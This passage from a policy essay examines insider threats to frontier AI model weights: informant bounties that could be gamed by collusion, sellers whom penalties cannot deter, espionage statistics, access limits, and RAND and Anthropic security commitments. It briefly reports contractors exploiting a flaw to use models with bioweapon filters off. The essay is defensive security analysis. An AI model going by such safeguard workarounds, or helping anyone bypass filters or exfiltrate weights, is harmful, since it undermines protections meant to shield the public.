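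Two conspirators could also commit a real offence so that one can report the other and they can split the reward. Grunewald argues that this rarely makes sense if the reward is a share of the penalty. If one pays a $10 million fine and the other receives at most $3 million, together they lose at least $7 million.

That argument doesn't hold for a fixed bounty. Consider a contractor whose career is worth $1 million and who counts a year in prison as a loss of $2 million. He could steal a model, let a friend report him for a $5 million bounty and share the money. Even if he were certain to be caught and sentenced to one year, the two would gain $2 million. With a five-year sentence they would lose $6 million, so a bounty of this size is safe only if courts punish the theft severely. Fine-insured bounties have the same problem on a larger scale, because the insurer pays the fine and the reward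 can be bigger.

Someone could also cause his employer to break the law and then report it for the reward. Grunewald thinks this is extremely unlikely and knows of no example from other reward programmes. He adds that an attempt would at least expose weaknesses in the company's compliance. That benefit would be small in the case of weights, because the violation could permanently give a foreign buyer a working model.

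The Senate's bill doesn't expressly bar an informant who caused the violation from receiving an award. It excludes information obtained through a crime, but its exceptions for compliance staff also apply to that exclusion. IAPS suggests narrowing those exceptions. Denying any award to a person who planned or provoked the transfer would be simpler.

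## Sellers and buyers whom penalties do not reach

Rewards for informants raise the chance of catching someone who sells model weights, but some sellers would go ahead anyway. An undeterrable offender is someone who would commit the crime despite any penalty or chance of detection that a government could realistically achieve. The same person may be easy to deter at another time or with a different buyer. While he is undeterrable, the only way to stop him is to block his access to the files.

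### Why a penalty may have no effect

A foreign intelligence service that buys weights has little to fear from an American court, because its own government protects it. Its officers often work from embassies, and TRT World quotes a Swedish officer who wrote that diplomatic cover lets Russian intelligence officers operate in Sweden without risking prosecution. Diplomatic pressure may work better than criminal law, though perhaps not for long. CSIS, a Washington research institute, found that publicly reported Chinese espionage fell sharply after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial spying, but the fall reversed within a year. Exposure can also lead a government to hide its recruitment. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) reports that China responded to American scrutiny of its Thousand Talents Program by removing references to it and starting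 a new plan aimed at senior staff in private companies. None of this protects the engineer who sells to such a buyer, so the law can still deter him if he stays where he can be prosecuted.

A seller may flee the country. In August 2013 Monica Witt, a former US Air Force counterintelligence officer, flew from Dubai to Tehran. Prosecutors indicted her in February 2019, and in May 2026 the FBI was still offering $200,000 for information leading to her capture, according to Kancelaria Skarbiec's *The Sergeant Who Became Fatemah Zahra*. A seller who plans to flee does not expect to serve a prison term, so a longer one does not deter him. He still loses his country and, unless the buyer's government offers him a new job, his career. To deter him, a company has to detect the theft before he leaves.

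Another seller may act because someone has threatened his family, for example with his parents' imprisonment. No court would impose a sentence that he fears more than that. A harsher law may make him less willing to ask for help once he has taken a first step toward the sale. He needs a confidential way to report the threat and some assurance that he won't lose his job for reporting it.

People who act from conviction or grievance may think the result is worth a prison term. An engineer who believes a powerful model should belong to everyone, or who wants to hurt his employer, gains nothing that a court can confiscate. But many leakers hide their identity, which suggests that they fear punishment and that a higher chance of being caught would deter some of them.

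Finally, a seller may know the penalty but not expect to face trial. Court Watch cites court filings in which the US Navy sailor Jinchao Wei told a colleague that he thought someone was asking him to commit espionage. He sold secrets anyway. Doubling the sentence does not deter a seller who thinks he has no chance of getting caught, because his expected penalty is still zero. Such a seller is the easiest of these offenders to deter, because better detection and news of arrests might change his mind.

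### Americans who sold secrets

Spies are the best-documented group of insiders who sold secrets despite heavy penalties. US law allows life imprisonment, and in some cases death, for passing defence secrets to a foreign government. The Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, has collected espionage cases since the 1980s. The department created it in response to the case of John Walker, a Navy radioman who spied for about 20 years before his arrest in 1985.

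*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), the fourth in a PERSEREC series, describes 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Most passed national security information to a foreign government, but the cases also include leaks to the press, export violations and economic espionage. The table groups the offenders by when they began offending.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
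|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Resentment, usually about work, was the only or main motive | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Received no payment | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
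| Sentenced to ten years or more, including life | 51% | 51% | 33% |

The shares for payment and sentences leave out people for whom Herbig had no information. She inferred motives from public sources, which she acknowledges is subjective.

Money was the most common motive, but in the latest group it was the sole motive for only seven of 67 people. Most of the others had several motives. Coercion was the main motive in only five of the 209 cases, and those five all began before 1980. Coercion may be a greater danger for AI companies than these figures suggest, because many of their engineers have relatives in countries where the police could threaten them.

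Spies also sold secrets for little money. Herbig had payment information for 172 people. Of these, 94 received nothing, often because the authorities caught them first. Of the 78 who were paid, 60 received less than $100,000 and only four received $1 million or more. More recently, Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, received $42,000 over roughly two years for selling information that included American plans for defending Taiwan, Court Watch reports. If prison and the loss of his career cost him the equivalent of $5 million, and he also had to forfeit the money, the sale made financial sense only if he put his chance of getting caught below about 0.8%.

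He may have thought the risk was that low, or he may never have thought about it in this way. Either possibility makes the break-even calculations for a $10 million offer less reliable. A foreign intelligence service may not need to offer that much if it can find an employee with debts, a grudge or sympathy for its cause.

Herbig doesn't report how long the authorities took to detect each spy, but the length of a spy's career gives a rough minimum. Of the 155 people who passed information, 56 did so for at least five years. The Swedish Security Service's *Life imprisonment for gross espionage* (2023) describes two men who had spied for Russia for ten years before a court sentenced one to life and the other to almost ten years. Detection can be much faster. According to the Justice Department, a State Department employee, Schena, accepted $10,000 and a phone in August 2024 and was under surveillance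 by the following February. In between, he had photographed and sent at least four secret documents.

Stopping a seller of weights before the first delivery matters more than how long he spies. The authorities did so with 54 of the 209 offenders in Herbig's study, or 26%. The true share is probably lower, because the study leaves out spies who were never caught. The Swedish Defence Research Agency also suspects that there are many unreported cases beyond the 70 convicted spies in its European study, according to Nordic Defence Sector.

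Herbig's record of offenders leaves out everyone whom the threat of prison stopped, so it does not show that heavy sentences are useless. A little over four million Americans held security clearances in 2015, yet she counted fewer than three new offenders per year after 1990. Vetting, loyalty and fear of prison together seem to keep almost everyone from offending.

This is still little reassurance for a frontier developer. If the true number of offenders was 100 times higher, about one cleared person in 16,000 started spying each year. At that rate, a company with 1,000 people able to copy its weights would face a 6% chance of a theft each year, compared with about 0.1% for a company with 20. The risk per person may be higher for weights, since few people with clearances handle anything a foreign government wants as much.

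### The argument for prevention

The existence of undeterrable sellers leads many security specialists to an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. The sale of a frontier model's weights may do vast harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Punishment comes only after the sale.
3. No offender can pay for the harm.
4. Limits on access must therefore come before penalties.

The claim that a sale is irreversible is hard to dispute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. But those leaks, of models from Meta and Mistral, did no obvious catastrophic damage. The scale of the harm depends on what the model can do and how soon anyone can download an equally good one. The argument therefore supports very strict limits for a dangerous new model and looser ones once it is out of date.

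As with other crimes, the threat of punishment can deter a sale even though the punishment itself would come afterwards. But one failure of deterrence is enough to lose the model, which is a reason to add other protection alongside penalties.

Individual engineers who sell model weights are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for harm on the scale a sale could cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared legal liability, which makes people pay for harm they have caused, with regulation, which tells them in advance what precautions to take. He argued that regulation has the advantage if the responsible party couldn't pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. Both conditions hold for a secret seller of weights. Liability has the advantage if companies know more than officials about the risks and the cost of reducing them, and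 it is often cheaper to run because courts act only after someone suffers harm.

An AI company's own loss from a theft of its model may be much smaller than the public's. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that a $50 million security programme would cut the yearly chance of a theft by one percentage point. The programme would be worth $220 million a year to society as a whole but $20 million to the company, which therefore has no commercial reason to pay for it. Companies still have strong commercial reasons to protect their models, and more money than their engineers. They also know far more about their own systems than any regulator does, which is a good reason to be wary of detailed security rules.

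Making the company liable for the other $20 billion would close the gap, if it could pay and victims could prove that the stolen model had caused their losses. A court might never be able to trace a cyberattack to a particular set of weights. Shavell's comparison therefore favours requiring precautions in advance for the largest harms, probably by setting a result that the company must achieve and letting its engineers choose the methods. He argued that society should often use both regulation and liability.

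Access limits should come first only in the sense that a developer shouldn't hand out access and rely on the fear of prison. Some people still have to work with the weights, and penalties have to deter them.

### How access limits help deterrence

Limiting access to the weights also makes the threat of penalties more credible to the people who still have access, because they know a thief among them is more likely to be identified. If a stolen copy turns up, investigators may never find the thief among 1,000 people who could have taken it, but they have a much better chance with 20.

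Fewer users also produce fewer false alarms. Suppose each authorised person opens the files once a day, and monitoring wrongly flags 1% of these sessions. A company with 1,000 authorised people gets ten false alarms a day and will soon start ignoring them. With 20 people it gets one every five days, and its staff can investigate each one properly.

A rule that two people must approve any access to the weights also makes rewards for informants more useful. A thief who could otherwise act alone has to deceive or recruit a colleague, who might turn him in.

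When few people have access to the weights, each becomes a more attractive target for bribery or threats, and some of them probably run the monitoring. Approval rules, however they are arranged, don't help much if the head of the company wants to sell.

### What RAND and the AI companies propose

Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including staff of frontier AI companies, RAND urged developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, authorise fewer people to access them and set up insider-threat programmes. It also recommended several layers of protection, in case one fails, and tests by outside specialists who imitate real attackers. RAND judged most of these measures feasible within about a year, but said in 2024 that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states.

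Frontier companies have adopted some of this language. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, for example, used RAND's security levels. Anthropic has published more than most about insiders, including the limits of its commitments. In October 2024, it planned to end standing access to weights, require a colleague's approval for temporary access, and plant fake weights to expose intruders. These plans were part of its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

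In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, according to its list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy counted insiders as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The exclusion therefore covered the employees best placed to sell a model. Anthropic may still have had controls against them, but it no longer promised that the standard would stop them.

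Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In the version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's plans and recommendations neither repeat nor withdraw the earlier exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which did not cover those insiders. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including "concerning behavior by insiders".

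Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. Once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic thinks developers should make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unless other companies do too.

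Contractors can also be insider threats. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors took no weights, and Anthropic stopped them within 90 minutes of learning about the misuse, but the flaw had been open for several weeks. The case is a small example of a person reporting something that monitoring had missed.

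### What close monitoring costs

Security measures that would stop a determined insider also restrict honest employees. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted security experts about protecting research ideas, which are harder to guard than weights because they exist in conversations, documents and people's heads. At the third of five security levels, meant to stop disgruntled employees and criminal groups, staff start to notice the restrictions. At the fourth, meant to stop most operations by leading state-backed groups, employees might have to report personal relationships, follow strict travel rules and let the company review what they publish. The fifth could include living quarters on site.

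The experts mostly agreed that such measures slow research and damage collaboration, but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict less with research in the case of weights, because a company can restrict access to one set of files without controlling every conversation. That is a strong argument for restricting the files tightly and leaving most researchers alone.

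Monitoring can also weaken the loyalty that stops most employees from stealing. In the call-centre experiment, employees' response to weaker monitoring depended partly on how well they thought the company treated them. An AI researcher who thinks his employer reads everything he writes may become resentful, and resentment was the main motive of 27 of Herbig's 209 offenders. He may also hesitate to report an unlawful sale by the company to a regulator. Developers that monitor staff therefore need a reporting channel that managers cannot watch.

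Suspicion may also fall on employees because of their nationality. In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and trade-secret theft for China's benefit. It came to include many university scientists whom prosecutors accused of hiding Chinese funding or jobs. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants in December 2021. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of all the defendants, though many of the others were abroad or awaiting trial.

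The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who oversaw national security prosecutions, said he had found no bias in the decisions to prosecute, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Scientists who felt unsafe may have been more likely to respond, and hostility during the pandemic probably added to their fear. Still, the percentages are high enough to concern any employer that depends on such researchers.

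AI companies depend heavily on researchers from China. The research group MacroPolo estimated that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. If suspicion drove away a tenth of them, those institutions would lose almost 4% of their top AI researchers. Some would join Chinese competitors, which would gain their knowledge without any theft of files.

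Nationality is also a poor way to find thieves. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, identified 1,485 spies who targeted the US government or private organisations on American soil from 1990 to 2019. That is about 50 a year. Even if all of them had been immigrants, there would have been fewer than three a year for every million immigrants in the country. The rate must be higher among people with access to valuable secrets, but nearly everyone a company singled out would still be innocent. It would also overlook the many offenders born in the United States, who made up 65% of American spies in PERSEREC's 2008 study, according to Secrecy News. (That study covered only Americans, so it doesn't measure the risk from foreign nationals.)

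A company can avoid much of this damage by basing its checks on access to the weights and applying them equally to everyone who has it. If that group is small, the company can explain the checks to each person and pay extra for the inconvenience. The danger of coercion depends partly on where an employee's relatives live, but a company can address that by offering confidential help to anyone who receives a threat.
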